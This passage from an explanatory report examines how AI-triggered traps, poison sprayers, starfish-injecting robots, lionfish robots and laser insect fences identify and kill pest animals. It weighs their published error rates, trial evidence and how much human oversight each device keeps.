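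The Predator Free Te Kinga project, on the South Island's West Coast, also tested the traps in the wild, leaving them out unarmed for a year and monitoring them with trail cameras. No kea touched them. That is reassuring about how kea behave on that mountain, but it doesn't show that the classifier can recognise a kea, because it was never tested on one.

#### The evidence from Bluff Hill

The most detailed test comes from the environment trust for Bluff Hill (Motupōhue), at the southern end of the South Island, which has about 100 AT520s (BHMET, 2025). The trust found the classifier's labels so unreliable that it has never let the classifier arm the traps selectively, so they work like AT220s with a camera inside.

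In early 2026, the trust checked about 2,500 images by eye and found that the classifier had labelled 67% of them correctly. Many of the errors were birds labelled "none", a label that would not have armed a trap. The trust's counts are more useful when regrouped by whether the label would have helped to arm the trap.

| What the image showed | Labelled rodent or possum | Labelled bird or none | Total |
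|---|---|---|---|
| Rodent or possum | 105 | 199 | 304 |
| Bird | 10 | 1,555 | 1,565 |
| Nothing | 5 | 577 | 582 |

The classifier recognised about a third of the predator images as predators. This figure understates how often it would recognise a live animal entering the trap, because most of the possums it missed were already dead under the closed kill bar. Many of the rodents it missed were mice feeding from the bait cup with only their backs visible.

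The ten birds labelled as rodents worry the trust more. It estimates that selective arming would put about ten birds a week at risk. The trap arms only after two identifications, but a bird whose posture makes it look like a mouse in one picture usually still looks like one in the next. The trust compared labels rather than confidence scores, so some of the ten might not have reached the 80% threshold.

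These results do not contradict those from the kea enclosure. The birds that enter the Bluff traps are mostly waxeyes, songbirds small enough to look like a mouse when they bend over the bait, whereas kea are too large to look like one. A trap can be safe for one native bird and risky for another, so neither test supports the claim that the traps are safe for native birds in general.

The trust's kill figures also help separate the benefits of recognition and self-resetting, which publicity for these traps tends to combine. Between July and December 2025, 64 AT520s on the hill killed 302 animals, or 4.7 per trap, while the 1,031 manual traps averaged 0.26. Selective arming was off, so recognition cannot explain the difference. Some of it may reflect where the traps stand, but most of it probably comes from the AT520 resetting itself and being ready again the same night.

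Even so, the trust counted more than 25 interactions for every kill. Stoats remain a particular problem because they are active by day, when the traps are off. A reliable classifier could let the traps stay on in daylight, which might be its greatest value on Bluff Hill. The version the trust tested had no label for stoats, only bird, rodent, possum and none.

### The Multi-trap: a classifier that fires the trap

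Critter Solutions' Multi-trap has no plate or beam for the animal to touch. Users choose which species to target. The trap fires as soon as the classifier has made its three identifications, usually at about 95%, and the animal is in position. It then resets and can send its owner a picture of what it struck.

Requiring three identifications guards well against a single bad picture, but less well against an animal that is repeatedly misidentified from the same angle, as the waxeyes were at Bluff. Each strict condition also makes it more likely that a stoat will leave before the trap fires, which is the more serious mistake for a project hunting its last few stoats.

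The public evidence comes from the developer and one user. In Scoop's *Ground-breaking Automated Species-specific AI Traps Move Closer To Commercial Production*, the developer announced that every firing at an identified possum had killed it. The first possum died within an hour on the first night of field testing. These results show that the mechanism kills the possums it hits, but not how many possums left without being hit or how the system classified birds.

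On Waiheke, the traps spent several months recording local wildlife without firing. Frank Lepera, who manages the island's stoat work, told Predator Free NZ that the traps never classified a non-target animal, such as a weka, as a target in that time. His account is encouraging, especially since he doesn't sell the traps, but he didn't say how many encounters there were. A clean record over 20 visits would be much weaker evidence than one over 2,000.

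The difficulty of identifying targets also depends on the country. Critter Solutions' traps are killing feral cats in Australia, where possums are a protected native animal rather than a pest. Helen Blackie, the company's research lead, told RNZ that the classifier needs very good training data to tell a black cat from a black possum.

### The Spitfire: poison on the belly

The Spitfire has been tested in published scientific trials, while none have yet been cited for the two AI traps. Like the Felixer, it relies on the animal grooming itself, but it sprays the animal's belly at close range. DOC first explored the idea more than 15 years ago as a platform on a tree that would trigger only for an animal of the right size and shape. The versions for rats and stoats fired as the animal passed through a tunnel.

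Envico Technologies revived the plans in 2019. According to Predator Free NZ's *The Spitfire*, its engineers studied possums in the wild to find a behaviour that other animals do not share, and built the trigger around an array of sensors. The new design selects animals by their behaviour as well as the physical traits used in the early design.

Three papers report how well the spraying works. *A new toxin delivery device for stoats* (2018) describes a field pilot in Otago in late 2013. *Developing a new resetting tool for controlling rats* (Murphy, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) compares four poisons on caged rats. *A novel device for controlling brushtail possums (Trichosurus vulpecula)* describes tests of a closely related machine in pens and in a small patch of beech forest.

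| Species | Poison | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stoat | PAPP | Field | Chance of detecting stoats on camera fell by 77–90% within six weeks |
| Rat | 1080, brodifacoum or zinc phosphide | Cages | More than 85% swallowed a lethal dose |
| Rat | Cholecalciferol | Cages | 58% died |
| Possum | Zinc phosphide | Pens | Eight of nine died |
| Possum | Zinc phosphide | Field | Eight of nine collared possums with known fates died |

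The possums in the pens died an average of 4.6 hours after swallowing the poison. Murphy and colleagues also ran a one-month field pilot with 1080, and rat and stoat numbers both fell. The stoats may have been poisoned by walking through the tunnels or by eating poisoned rats.

These are good results for a delivery method. Cameron Baker, Envico's chief executive, says "it's game over" for any animal that interacts with the device, but that is more than the cage trials support. The trials also provide little evidence about selectivity, because they mainly measured whether a sprayed target died, not which other animals set the device off. The hardware was also unreliable. Some of the stoat devices had malfunctioned within six weeks, and the rat version needed re-engineering.

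The Department of Conservation has since listed the stoat Spitfire with PAPP among its discontinued projects. It is funding a 1080 gel for stoats instead, and a gel for rats and possums that combines the poisons cholecalciferol and diphacinone.

Envico says the current Spitfire can treat up to 100 animals and run for a year between services, and the company aims to price it below NZ$400. The device still needs regulatory approval in New Zealand, but it is already in use in French Polynesia and in Texas, where it also gives medicine to opossums, which are about the same size and shape as New Zealand's possums.

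### Designs that leave more to people

Some of the same recognition technology goes into devices that do not kill. The DOC AI Cam, which the non-profit Cacophony Project developed, records passing animals by their heat. Software identifies the species and sends an alert to somebody's phone, and that person decides what to do. DOC reported that staff used two of the cameras in their response to a rat on Motutapu, a pest-free island near Auckland.

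The Cacophony Project's *Trial Results* found its thermal cameras 3.5 times as sensitive to possums as ordinary trail cameras, in a test in a grassy enclosure. If the software cannot clearly identify an animal, it flags the recording for a person to check, according to 1News' *Artificial intelligence joins predator free fight* (2023). A kill trap in the forest cannot refer an uncertain identification to a person, so it has to be set either to strike in such cases or to hold off.

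The same project is developing the high interaction rate trap, a wide, open live-capture trap for animals that avoid boxes. Its sides close when a sensor detects an animal, so the animal does not have to step on a plate. In 2021, Scoop's *Kiwi ingenuity developing predator eradication technology* reported that the project's footage suggested existing traps might miss up to 99% of the chances to catch a passing predator. The Cacophony Project's *High Interaction Rate Trap* says that the new trap's interaction rate is more than ten times that of other live-capture traps, and that it can reset itself for up to four catches.

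The Cacophony Project's *First crack at a digital trigger* describes a trigger meant to catch every predator. Its developers were "not too worried about false positives", such as a moth flying near the camera. That is a sensible priority for a cage, which can reset after a false alarm. But the project is also testing an AI trigger and an automatic killing mechanism for future versions. In those traps, a false positive could kill a kiwi, so the trigger would need to be much more cautious than the one first planned.

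### Where the traps are running

Managers buy AI traps largely to save labour, and the published service intervals show why.

| Place | New traps | Visits with the new traps | Visits before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Te Kinga | AT520-AI | Up to six months apart | Three weeks to three months apart |
| Northland | 150 AT520-AI | Up to three months apart | Daily |
| Heaphy Track | 75 AI traps | Yearly | Monthly or four-monthly |

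At Te Kinga, where the project aims to remove every possum from 3,700 hectares, each trap costs NZ$1,030. The alternative is for staff to fly in by helicopter and walk for five hours to service a trap that may have caught something months earlier. Predator Free NZ reports that the project expects large savings and has ordered more traps. Staff sometimes have to move a trap 20 metres from the best spot for possums to get a radio signal, and lightning has destroyed one of the radio relays.

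The Northland traps are split evenly between Whangārei Heads and the Bay of Islands. Piper (2026) reported in *AI traps and drones boost fight to protect kiwi from predators* that one of them caught 28 possums in 14 days. Farmers at Whangārei Heads also like having fewer people walking through their paddocks at lambing time. These are users' accounts of selected successes, and a single trap's best fortnight is weak evidence of how well the other 149 work.

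Traps that need fewer visits can take just as much work. Each Bluff trap produces about ten images a day, and because BHMET cannot rely on the labels, it has had to look through around 1,000 images daily, which it considers unaffordable in the long term. Its first batch of camera units also failed in the local weather. Such a fault could go unnoticed for months if a trap stops reporting and nobody visits it.

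The radio link can also let a person decide when a trap fires. At Southern Lakes Sanctuary, Philip Green has placed a live-capture cat trap beside a possum trap because cats have learned that the sound of the possum trap means food. He plans to fire the empty possum trap remotely, so that a cat comes to the noise and finds only the bait in the cat trap, RNZ reported.

DOC installed its own first network of AI traps in March 2026 on the Heaphy Track, a popular walking route in the north-west of the South Island. DOC (2026) announced 35 traps around three huts and another 40 around two populations of critically threatened *Powelliphanta* snails, which rats eat. Compensation from a mining company paid for them. DOC calls the installation a trial and describes the traps as "far safer for curious native birds", but its announcement doesn't include an error rate.

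The Heaphy traps have no published results yet. In August, DOC's *Bat boom around the Heaphy Track* (2026) reported that average bat passes near the track had risen from 1.79 in 2018 to 6.75. The recorders ran in February, before DOC announced the new traps, and the department attributes the increase to its existing trapping and aerial poisoning.

In January 2026, two months before the Heaphy announcement, DOC responded to a request for evaluations of its AI systems by saying that it had done no formal ones and that feedback on productivity was anecdotal. In the same letter, DOC described a policy of "keeping humans in the loop for critical decisions". No person approves a strike by a Heaphy trap, so DOC either does not regard killing an individual rat as a critical decision or did not write the policy with traps in mind.

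## How do underwater robots find and kill starfish and lionfish?

Unlike Felixers and AI traps, which wait for an animal to come to them, an underwater robot has to search for its target, get within reach without hitting the reef, and then strike. Engineers have built starfish-hunting robots that can do all of this, but divers still do the killing on the Great Barrier Reef.

### The starfish and the divers

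The crown-of-thorns starfish (COTS) is a large, spiny, venomous starfish that eats coral and is native to the Great Barrier Reef. One starfish per hectare does little harm, but 15 are more than the coral can sustain, according to *Underwater Drone Hunts Coral-Eating Crown-of-Thorns Starfish*, an article from the American engineering society ASME. In an outbreak, the starfish can eat 90% of the live coral on a reef, according to the COTS Control Innovation Program's *Synthesis and Impact Report* (2025).

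A control programme has operated on the reef since 2012 and now has five or six vessels and more than 100 trained crew. According to *The COTS Surveillance System (CSS)* (Bainbridge, Armin and colleagues, 2025), the crews first survey a reef by manta tow, in which a boat tows an observer around the reef's edge. If the observer sees about one starfish or more in two minutes, divers follow and inject the starfish with bile salts or vinegar.

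Divers used to inject each starfish ten times or more. In 2014, researchers at James Cook University introduced a bile-salt solution that needs only one injection and can kill within 24 hours, as IEEE Spectrum's *Poison-Injecting Robot Submarine Assassinates Sea Stars to Save Coral Reefs* reported. This made a killing robot practical, because it no longer had to keep track of which starfish it had injected and return to inject them again.

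### How COTSbot stings a starfish

Matthew Dunbabin, a roboticist at Queensland University of Technology (QUT), had worked on the problem since the early 2000s. At that stage the robot was only meant to find starfish, and *Toward robust image detection of crown-of-thorns starfish for autonomous population monitoring* (Clement, Dunbabin and Wyeth, 2005) dealt with how to recognise them in images. Dunbabin's early detector looked for a spiky texture, which some corals also have, and reached about 65% accuracy.

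Dunbabin and a colleague, Feras Dayoub, then trained a classifier to recognise starfish by shape, structure and colour. Many of the training pictures came from cameras worn by the divers who cull starfish. They also added an injector, and the resulting robot, the yellow, torpedo-shaped COTSbot, was ready in 2015. It is 1.35 metres long and weighs about 30 kilograms, according to QUT's *Eliminating invasive reef species*.

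COTSbot searches a set area in straight lines. It navigates with a forward-facing camera and an acoustic sensor that measures its speed over the seabed. Its five thrusters let it hover. Two more cameras point down at the coral, and an onboard computer checks their images for starfish more than seven times a second, according to Vision Systems Design's *Autonomous underwater vehicle designed to destroy harmful starfish successfully deployed* (2016).

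Dayoub, Dunbabin and Corke (2015), in *Robotic detection and tracking of Crown-of-Thorns starfish*, describe a classifier that detects starfish by combining the votes of many simple decision trees. A tracking program keeps many estimates of a starfish's position, shifts them as the picture moves, and gives more weight to those where the classifier's score is high. The robot can then follow one starfish from picture to picture instead of searching for it again in each one.

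COTSbot's cameras work best 1.1 metres above the reef, because the picture loses focus any closer and starfish blend into the coral from higher up. The injection arm is only 0.9 metres long, so the robot searches at 1.1 metres, drops about 20 centimetres when it detects a starfish, fires the needle, retracts it and climbs again. The manoeuvre takes about five seconds. The robot carries two litres of poison, enough for 200 injections, and can run for six to eight hours.

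If the classifier can't identify an object with enough confidence, COTSbot photographs it instead of injecting it. A person checks the photo later, and the developers use the answer to improve the classifier. Missing a starfish matters little because QUT planned for divers to follow a few days later and kill those that remained. A careless injection could cause more trouble, since the needle might lodge in the coral and someone would have to dive down to free it. According to IEEE Spectrum, the bile-salt solution is harmless to everything else on the reef, so a mistake by COTSbot should do much less damage than one by a Felixer or a kill trap.

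RangerBot followed in 2018 and is smaller, at 75 centimetres and 15 kilograms. The designers dropped the acoustic speed sensor, which costs about $35,000, and used cameras to measure how far the robot had moved over the seabed. They hoped to build each robot for between $5,000 and $10,000. An operator can learn to control it from a tablet in about 15 minutes, according to the Great Barrier Reef Foundation's *Robot reef protector sees a new way to check Great Barrier Reef*.

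### What the detection figures mean

IEEE Spectrum quoted detection performance of "well over 99%" for COTSbot, and the Great Barrier Reef Foundation gave RangerBot's accuracy as 99.4%. Neither described the test behind its figure. Dayoub and colleagues described a laboratory test in which a robotic arm moved a camera over life-size pictures of starfish on a reef.

An accuracy figure is hard to interpret unless the reader knows what share of the test pictures contained a starfish. If only one in 200 did, a program that never detected a starfish would be 99.5% accurate.

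Figures are better documented for the COTS Surveillance System, a towed camera sled that Bainbridge and colleagues developed for the control programme. They tested its classifier on 1,499 reef photographs in which people had marked the starfish.

| Test | Starfish detected | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Each photograph separately | About 87% | About 87% |
| 61 starfish, each tracked across several photographs | About 92% | About 93% |

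Tracking improves the result because each starfish appeared in about 16 photographs on average, and the classifier has to recognise it in only one.

False alarms would probably make up a larger share of detections in a real survey than in this test, because far fewer of the photographs would contain starfish. Starfish appeared in 61% of the test photographs, but people found them in only about 1% of the 640,000 that the sled took during its development. The 92% figure covers only starfish that a person could see in the photographs, not those hidden under the coral.

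Most false alarms involve shapes, such as some corals and sponges, that resemble a starfish with only a few arms showing. Bainbridge and colleagues tuned the survey classifier to miss as few starfish as possible and accepted extra false alarms, since a crew member can check each detection on a tablet. For COTSbot, Dayoub aimed to avoid false alarms altogether. Connecting the survey classifier to a needle would probably require a higher confidence threshold, and the classifier would then miss more starfish.

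### Has either robot killed starfish without approval?

COTSbot's first sea trial, in Moreton Bay near Brisbane, tested its mechanical parts and navigation, according to QUT (2015). For much of the later trials on the Great Barrier Reef, a tether connected the robot to a boat. The researchers were in the loop, watching through its cameras, verifying every starfish it identified and approving each injection beforehand. Once satisfied with its supervised work, they moved from in the loop to on the loop and "monitored its autonomous efforts", as Vision Systems Design put it.

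QUT's *COTSbot eliminating invasive reef species* mentions only the trials in which people verified each identification. Vision Systems Design, drawing on the university's press release, reports that COTSbot autonomously navigated, detected starfish and destroyed them. ASME mentions several hundred runs and "many" injected starfish. None of the three gives the number of starfish killed, with or without human approval.

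Dunn (2024), in *Crown of Thorns Starfish On the Great Barrier Reef*, found no online video of either robot injecting a starfish, and no mention of RangerBot doing so after 2018. Dunn works for a company that has built a piloted drone for injecting starfish, so this criticism comes from a competitor. Still, a university whose robot had culled thousands of starfish would surely have published the number.

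COTSbot probably killed some starfish in 2016 without a person approving each injection, while its developers watched. The evidence that RangerBot has done the same is weaker. The Great Barrier Reef Foundation announced that RangerBot can inject a starfish "once the identification is confirmed", but didn't specify whether a person or the software confirms it. Nothing suggests that either robot has worked at the scale of the divers, who killed 50,227 starfish in 2023–24, according to official figures that Dunn cites.

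### Why lionfish robots kept a pilot

Lionfish are venomous fish from the Indian and Pacific oceans. They have spread through the western Atlantic and the Caribbean since the 1980s, probably because American owners released them from aquariums. Small native fish do not recognise them as predators, so they are easy prey. Divers usually hunt lionfish with spears, but *How do you stop invasive lionfish?* (Akpan and Ehrichs, 2016) reports that the fish around Bermuda are densest about 60 metres down, where diving is dangerous.

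Colin Angle, then chief executive of the company that makes the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, visited Bermuda in 2015 and decided to build a robot to kill lionfish. He and the biochemist Erika Ebbel founded a non-profit, Robots in Service of the Environment (RISE). A year later, its volunteers were developing two prototypes. One carried a spear gun, and the other had an arm with two metal electrodes that would shock a lionfish between them. The engineers expected the current to flow almost straight between the electrodes, sparing other fish nearby.

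Both prototypes had video cameras so that a pilot could steer them from a boat or the shore. A remote pilot also controls RISE's later machine, which stuns a lionfish and then collects it. Collecting the fish matters because RISE hoped to interest fishermen who supply restaurants.

The long-term plan was for the robots to hunt by themselves, but there were good reasons to start with a human pilot. James Morris, an ecologist at the US ocean agency NOAA, questioned whether a robot could distinguish lionfish from other fish. A mistake would also matter more than with starfish, because a spear or a shock can kill any fish it hits. DJ Schubert of the Animal Welfare Institute worried about what would happen if the spear missed. A pilot can wait for a clear shot or give up on a bad one. Lionfish rarely flee when approached, which makes the pilot's job easier.

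The drawback is labour. John Rizzi, RISE's executive director, thought the western Atlantic might need thousands of machines, which would require thousands of pilots if each machine needs its own.

Students at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts have worked on removing the need for a human pilot. The *Lionfish Phase V MQP Final Report* (2022) describes their effort to give an underwater robot a new spearing mechanism, lionfish recognition by machine learning, and autonomous navigation. They had the university's swimming pool for testing, which is much easier to navigate than a reef.

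### Cameras search and divers kill

By 2025, the Great Barrier Reef programme had begun to automate the search for starfish but not the killing. A boat tows Bainbridge and colleagues' 1.1-metre sled 3 to 5 metres above the seabed. A classifier flags likely starfish on a tablet on the boat, where a crew member checks them, and the crew can then call in divers. The developers delivered three of these systems to the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park Authority in July 2025.

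Earlier computer-vision work also concentrated on surveys. Researchers released *The CSIRO Crown-of-Thorn Starfish Detection Dataset* (2021) to encourage better automated surveys. *A Real-time Edge-AI System for Reef Surveys* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector designed to help marine experts identify starfish. Bainbridge and colleagues mention automated culling only as something their system might help test in future. *Operationalizing the Crown-of-thorns starfish and coral monitoring design plan* (Lawrence, Gladish and colleagues, 2026) also covers monitoring.

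QUT still lists pest control among its robots' capabilities, but it also promotes the robots for restoring reefs. It says they can deliver three million coral larvae to damaged reefs in three hours.

Although surveys take up only about 10% of the control crews' time in the field, automating them could help because divers go to the wrong places when a survey is poor. The manta tow typically finds only about 5% of the starfish that other diver-based methods find. The sled doesn't yet save labour, since it needs a team of three, as the manta tow does. But its crew need not be trained ecologists, and surveying no longer uses up the divers' limited time under water.

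### What limits the robots

The sled also shows how hard it is to steer a machine close to coral. Bainbridge and colleagues tried to make it follow the terrain automatically, but its sonar covers only a small part of the reef ahead, and they did not get the feature ready for regular use. So an operator has to watch constantly for obstacles, even 3 to 5 metres above the bottom. COTSbot has to work at 1.1 metres and then go closer. Strong currents would make this harder, because the robot has to stay in position over the starfish while injecting it.

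Many starfish hide in crevices by day and come out to feed at night. COTSbot's greatest potential advantage may be that it can work in the dark, when divers seldom do. But a needle that strikes from above cannot reach an animal deep in a crevice. Divers can pull these starfish out with hooks, so the robots' designers always expected to need divers.

The number of starfish a robot can find probably limits its kills more than battery life or poison supply does. In 2023–24, divers averaged about one kill every 20 minutes. At that rate, COTSbot would kill about 24 starfish in an eight-hour mission, leaving most of its 200 doses unused. A robot might search faster than a diver, but it would have to find starfish about eight times as quickly to use every dose.

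The cost of each kill depends on density for the same reason. Dunn cites an official's figures of AUD 41 million for 320,000 starfish, or about AUD 128 each. If RangerBot met its target price and reduced the divers' work, it could pay for itself after roughly 40 to 80 kills, or slightly over 100 if that price is in US dollars. It would still need a boat and a crew, and nobody can work out its cost per kill without a published number of kills.

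Dunn's company says its starfish injector can be fitted to a piloted drone for less than AUD 5,000 in total, and aims for one injection every two minutes where starfish are densest. Another company, Oakford Offshore, tested a piloted machine on the reef in 2016 and saw only two starfish during the trip. The machine's operator believed the site had been chosen to check the results of an earlier cull.

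## How do machines identify and kill insects in flight?

A thousand insects may fly past an insect-killing laser in a minute, each staying in range for less than a second. By comparison, divers on the Great Barrier Reef kill about one starfish every 20 minutes.

The American astrophysicist Lowell Wood suggested using lasers against insects in the early 1980s, according to *RaspberryPI for mosquito neutralization by power laser* (2021). The best-documented attempt is the Photonic Fence. Intellectual Ventures Laboratory, a private laboratory in Washington State, began developing it in 2007. The system shoots selected insects that fly between two facing towers. Its developers wanted to keep malaria mosquitoes out of villages and clinics without insecticides, to which mosquitoes are becoming resistant.

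### From a silhouette to a laser pulse

*An optical system to detect, surveil, and kill flying insect vectors* (Patt, Makagon and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest version, with towers 30 metres apart. Lamps on each tower fill a zone 3 metres high and 30 centimetres thick with infrared light, and a panel on the other tower reflects the light back. An insect crossing the zone appears as a silhouette.

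A pair of cameras taking 100 pictures a second locates an insect's silhouette in three dimensions. If its size and speed fall within a set range, a fast-moving mirror keeps the insect centred in the view of another camera, which takes 1,500 pictures a second. Software then compares the insect's size, speed and other features with a database of target species. If they match a target species, a laser fires for 25 milliseconds.

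The developers also worked on identifying insects by their wingbeats. Wings reflect different amounts of light as they move, so the light reflected by an insect flickers in time with its wingbeats, a rhythm that falling leaves and drifting pollen don't produce. Software can extract the flicker's frequency with a Fourier transform, which separates a signal into its component frequencies. *Continuous monitoring of aerial density and circadian rhythms of flying insects* gives examples of 26.5 beats a second, typical of moths, and 410, typical of female mosquitoes.

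*Laser system for identification, tracking, and control of flying insects* (Mullen, Rutschman and colleagues, 2016) presented data to show that the system could distinguish a malaria mosquito from the Asian citrus psyllid, a sap-sucking insect about 3 millimetres long. *Photonic fence for pest control 'now practical'* (2016) reported that the system needed five wingbeats to identify an insect, which took 27 milliseconds for a psyllid. For a mosquito beating its wings 410 times a second, it would take about 12 milliseconds.

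Before firing, the system must check that nobody is in the way. Keller, Leahy and colleagues (2016), in *Laser induced mortality of Anopheles stephensi mosquitoes*, proposed a backstop to absorb pulses that miss, and a no-fire zone at the sides, where reflections could injure someone. The laser cannot fire while a person or large animal is in this zone. The sequence from first detection to the end of the pulse takes less than a tenth of a second, according to Optica's *Bug-zapping lasers could add new weapon to our insect-fighting arsenal* (2016).

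### How much light kills a mosquito

In the 2016 dose experiments, Keller and colleagues anaesthetised female malaria mosquitoes, aimed a laser at the thorax and counted the kills a day later. They used 84 mosquitoes for each laser setting. Following World Health Organization practice, they counted an insect as killed if it was dead or could no longer stand or fly properly.

In *Optical tracking and laser-induced mortality of insects during flight* (2020), Keller, Norton and colleagues then repeated the work on flying mosquitoes. They tested the mosquitoes one at a time in 20-centimetre cages 2 metres from the laser, using 40 insects for each dose. The beam was about 2.5 millimetres wide, and the pulses lasted about 25 milliseconds. The table gives the energy per square centimetre that killed 90% of the mosquitoes.

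| Laser light | Anaesthetised mosquitoes | Flying mosquitoes |
|---|---|---|
| Green (532 nm) | 1.8 J/cm² | 1.6 J/cm² |
| Infrared near 1,000 nm | 5.6 J/cm² | 12.9 J/cm² |
| Infrared near 1,500 nm | 4.0 J/cm² | 11.7 J/cm² |

Green light kills mosquitoes at low doses because their pigments absorb it strongly, but it can damage the human retina. Patt and colleagues therefore used infrared light at 1,550 nanometres, which is much safer for the retina. Their laser delivered 25 watts of power and about 0.6 joules per pulse, roughly eight times the energy green light would need.

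Accurate tracking mattered as much as the dose. In the first 80 flights, whether a mosquito survived depended almost entirely on how well the system kept it centred. After the team adjusted the mirror controls to keep the average tracking error below half a millimetre, tracking no longer affected survival.

The 2020 team also built a version that worked at 30 metres, and it killed all 15 mosquitoes they tested it on. This is encouraging, but a system with a true kill rate of only 80% would also kill all 15 in about one of every 28 such tests.

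### Trials on mosquitoes and crop pests

Patt and colleagues set up their towers in a long screened enclosure in a Florida citrus grove. They released insects on one side and counted how many they recovered on the other, first with the laser off and then with it on.

| Insect | Released per test | Recovered, laser off | Recovered, laser on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow fever mosquito | 350 | 134 (38%) | 3 (0.9%) |
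| Asian citrus psyllid | 600 | 112 (19%) | 22 (3.7%) and 14 (2.3%) |

Compared with the tests with the laser off, the fence stopped about 98% of the mosquitoes and 80% to 88% of the psyllids. The team ran only one laser-off test for each species, so they could not measure how much recovery varies between releases. Still, the difference for mosquitoes is so large that ordinary variation is unlikely to explain it.

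The psyllid spreads the bacterium thought to cause huanglongbing, a disease that kills citrus trees. Florida's citrus production has fallen by more than 70% since the disease arrived in 2005. In an earlier experiment that Patt and colleagues cite, 15 millijoules of blue light, about a fifth of what a mosquito needs, killed 90% of anaesthetised psyllids. Psyllids are hard to hit, however, because the developers designed the system for mosquito-sized targets.

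The 2020 study also tested the spotted wing drosophila, a fruit fly that damages soft fruit. Killing one took about a third less energy than killing a mosquito. The same team could rarely get psyllids to fly in the cages, so they could not establish a lethal dose for them in flight.

None of these trials shows whether the fence would protect a crop. An orchard is open on every side, insects can fly over a 3-metre barrier, and the psyllids that get through may be enough to spread the disease. Optica said in 2016 that field deployment was already practical. Eight years later, Patt and colleagues still described their version as a proof of concept, built for performance rather than to minimise size, weight and cost. All the published kill rates come from teams that included the fence's developers.

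### Where identification breaks down

To test whether the fence would harm pollinators, Patt and colleagues released ten male orchid bees, which are about the size of honeybees, and left the laser on for an hour. All ten survived. But if the fence killed one bee in ten on average, all ten would still survive about a third of the time.

A honeybee-sized insect is also easy to tell from a mosquito because it is much bigger. Speed alone would not have separated the two, since the mosquitoes typically flew at 0.4 to 1 metre per second and the bees at 0.5 to 2.5. The team did not test small bees, hoverflies or midges, which can match a mosquito in both size and speed.

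Their open-air trial gives more reason for concern. The researchers removed the screens from the middle of the enclosure, and at dusk the cameras detected more than 1,000 wild insects a minute. Releasing 10,000 mosquitoes barely changed the count. Yet the system detected markedly fewer insects on the nights when the laser was on than on the later nights when it was off.

Patt and colleagues take this as evidence that the laser works even among large numbers of insects. If so, it was probably killing many insects besides the released mosquitoes, since those made up so little of the total. Some would have been wild mosquitoes of the target species, which live in the area, but others may have been harmless. Alternatively, the weather or something else may have differed between the nights, in which case the trial provides little evidence about the laser. A species count of the dead insects could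 have helped settle the question, but the researchers did not report one.

Wingbeat frequency would help tell species apart, but it overlaps between them too. According to *Towards global insect biomonitoring with frugal methods*, it varies by about 25% within a single species. If each distinguishable band has to be a quarter higher than the last, only about a dozen fit between the moth's 26.5 beats a second and the mosquito's 410, while hundreds of species can be out on a summer evening.

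Temperature also makes wingbeat frequency less reliable for telling species apart. Mosquitoes and many other small insects beat their wings faster in warm air, so measurements from a warm laboratory may not fit the same species on a cool night. Keller and colleagues suggested in 2020 that the system might need to account for wind, rain and time of day, and planned tests with several species in the zone at once. The bee trial was a step toward this, but it involved only one species at a time.

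Other optical features can help identify an insect. Gebru et al. (2018), in *Multiband modulation for mosquito species recognition*, measured how mosquitoes reflect two infrared wavelengths and how they change the light's polarisation. Wing glossiness was especially useful for telling species apart. *Entomological Photonic Sensors* also reports that combining several such features distinguished species and sexes in controlled experiments. Neither result shows how often a laser using these methods would shoot the wrong insect outdoors.

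Failing to hit some insects could have a lasting effect, because the survivors breed. If some mosquitoes inherit a tendency to fly faster or higher than the system's limits, a widely used laser fence would favour them. Patt and colleagues argue that insects cannot evolve resistance to the laser because those it hits leave no more offspring, but their argument leaves out the insects it misses.

### Mosquito lasers on sale in 2026

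Photon Matrix, a company in Changzhou, China, has taken orders for a portable mosquito laser. Price (2026), in *Laser-wielding mosquito killer hits market promising to track and zap backyard pests*, gives a starting price of $988, or $1,088 for the outdoor model. The device combines lidar, radar and AI vision. More than 5,000 people have ordered one, but the company has repeatedly moved its delivery date. Xia (2026), in *China’s AI-powered laser mosquito zapper goes viral after crowdfunding success*, reported in June that mass production would not start until August. In October, 정 (2026), in *모기 보이면 레이저 발사⋯中 스타트업, 상용화 나섰다*, reported that shipments were due to begin that month.

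The company's claims about selectivity are hard to reconcile. *6600元 国产激光灭蚊器Photon Matrix开始量产 首批设备本月发出* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays the claim that the device recognises mosquitoes by wingbeat and body shape and never harms bees, dragonflies or butterflies. But the makers also say it can target sandflies and fruit flies, according to *Photon Matrix Anti-Mosquito Laser Dome. Is it real?* (2026). The stated limits are that a target must be 2 to 20 millimetres long and fly no faster than 1 metre per second. A slow-flying honeybee fits both, so its safety would depend entirely on the wingbeat check.

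The same Chinese article gives a lock-on time of 3 milliseconds, in which a mosquito completes barely more than one wingbeat. The Photonic Fence needed five wingbeats to identify an insect, so the device in the article either identifies the insect before the 3 milliseconds begin or does not measure wingbeats the way the fence did.

Mugglehead's *Photon Matrix makes mini air defence system for taking out mosquitoes* notes that the laser is Class 4, the most hazardous category. Software has to stop it from firing when people or pets are near, but a fault or a reflective surface could still endanger their eyes. ZME Science found no test data on the product's crowdfunding page, and 凤凰网 says that most evidence of its performance comes from the company's own videos.

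Hobbyists have built similar machines. *This Homemade Laser System 'Successfully Eliminated' Every Mosquito In Its Creator's Home* (Bradley, 2026) describes one made from a DSLR camera, robotics equipment and machine-learning software. The claim in the headline comes from the machine's creator, and no controlled trial supports it.

### Oversight without approving each kill

No person could approve these kills one by one. People need about a quarter of a second just to react to something they see, and by then the fence has identified the insect and finished firing. Slowing the machine down would not help much, because the insect would have left the zone. There would also be too many kills to review. Patt and colleagues' laser typically hit one or two mosquitoes a second and reached seven at its fastest. At two a second, it would kill 14,400 insects in two hours.

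People therefore have to control the laser beforehand by choosing the species, place and threshold, as with the other devices. They can also choose when it runs. For example, running it only when the target mosquito is active and most bees are not could spare more bees than a better classifier would. With a consumer product, the manufacturer makes many of these choices, and the buyer mainly decides where to put the device and when to turn it on.

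People can also check a sample of the dead insects. Patt and colleagues laid white fabric and sticky mats under the zone to collect the insects that fell. If an entomologist identified 300 randomly chosen dead insects and found no bees, bees would probably make up less than 1% of the kills. That could still be a lot of bees, since 1% of 14,400 kills is 144 in an evening. The fence also saves images and flight paths, so staff can run it in the equivalent of photo-only mode. However, identifying the exact species usually requires examining the body under a microscope, because a silhouette often doesn't show enough detail.

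Finally, a person can switch the machine off. This puts a human on the loop for the operation as a whole, but not for any individual kill. The usefulness of the switch also depends on the sampling, because an operator who never looks at the dead insects cannot know that something is wrong.

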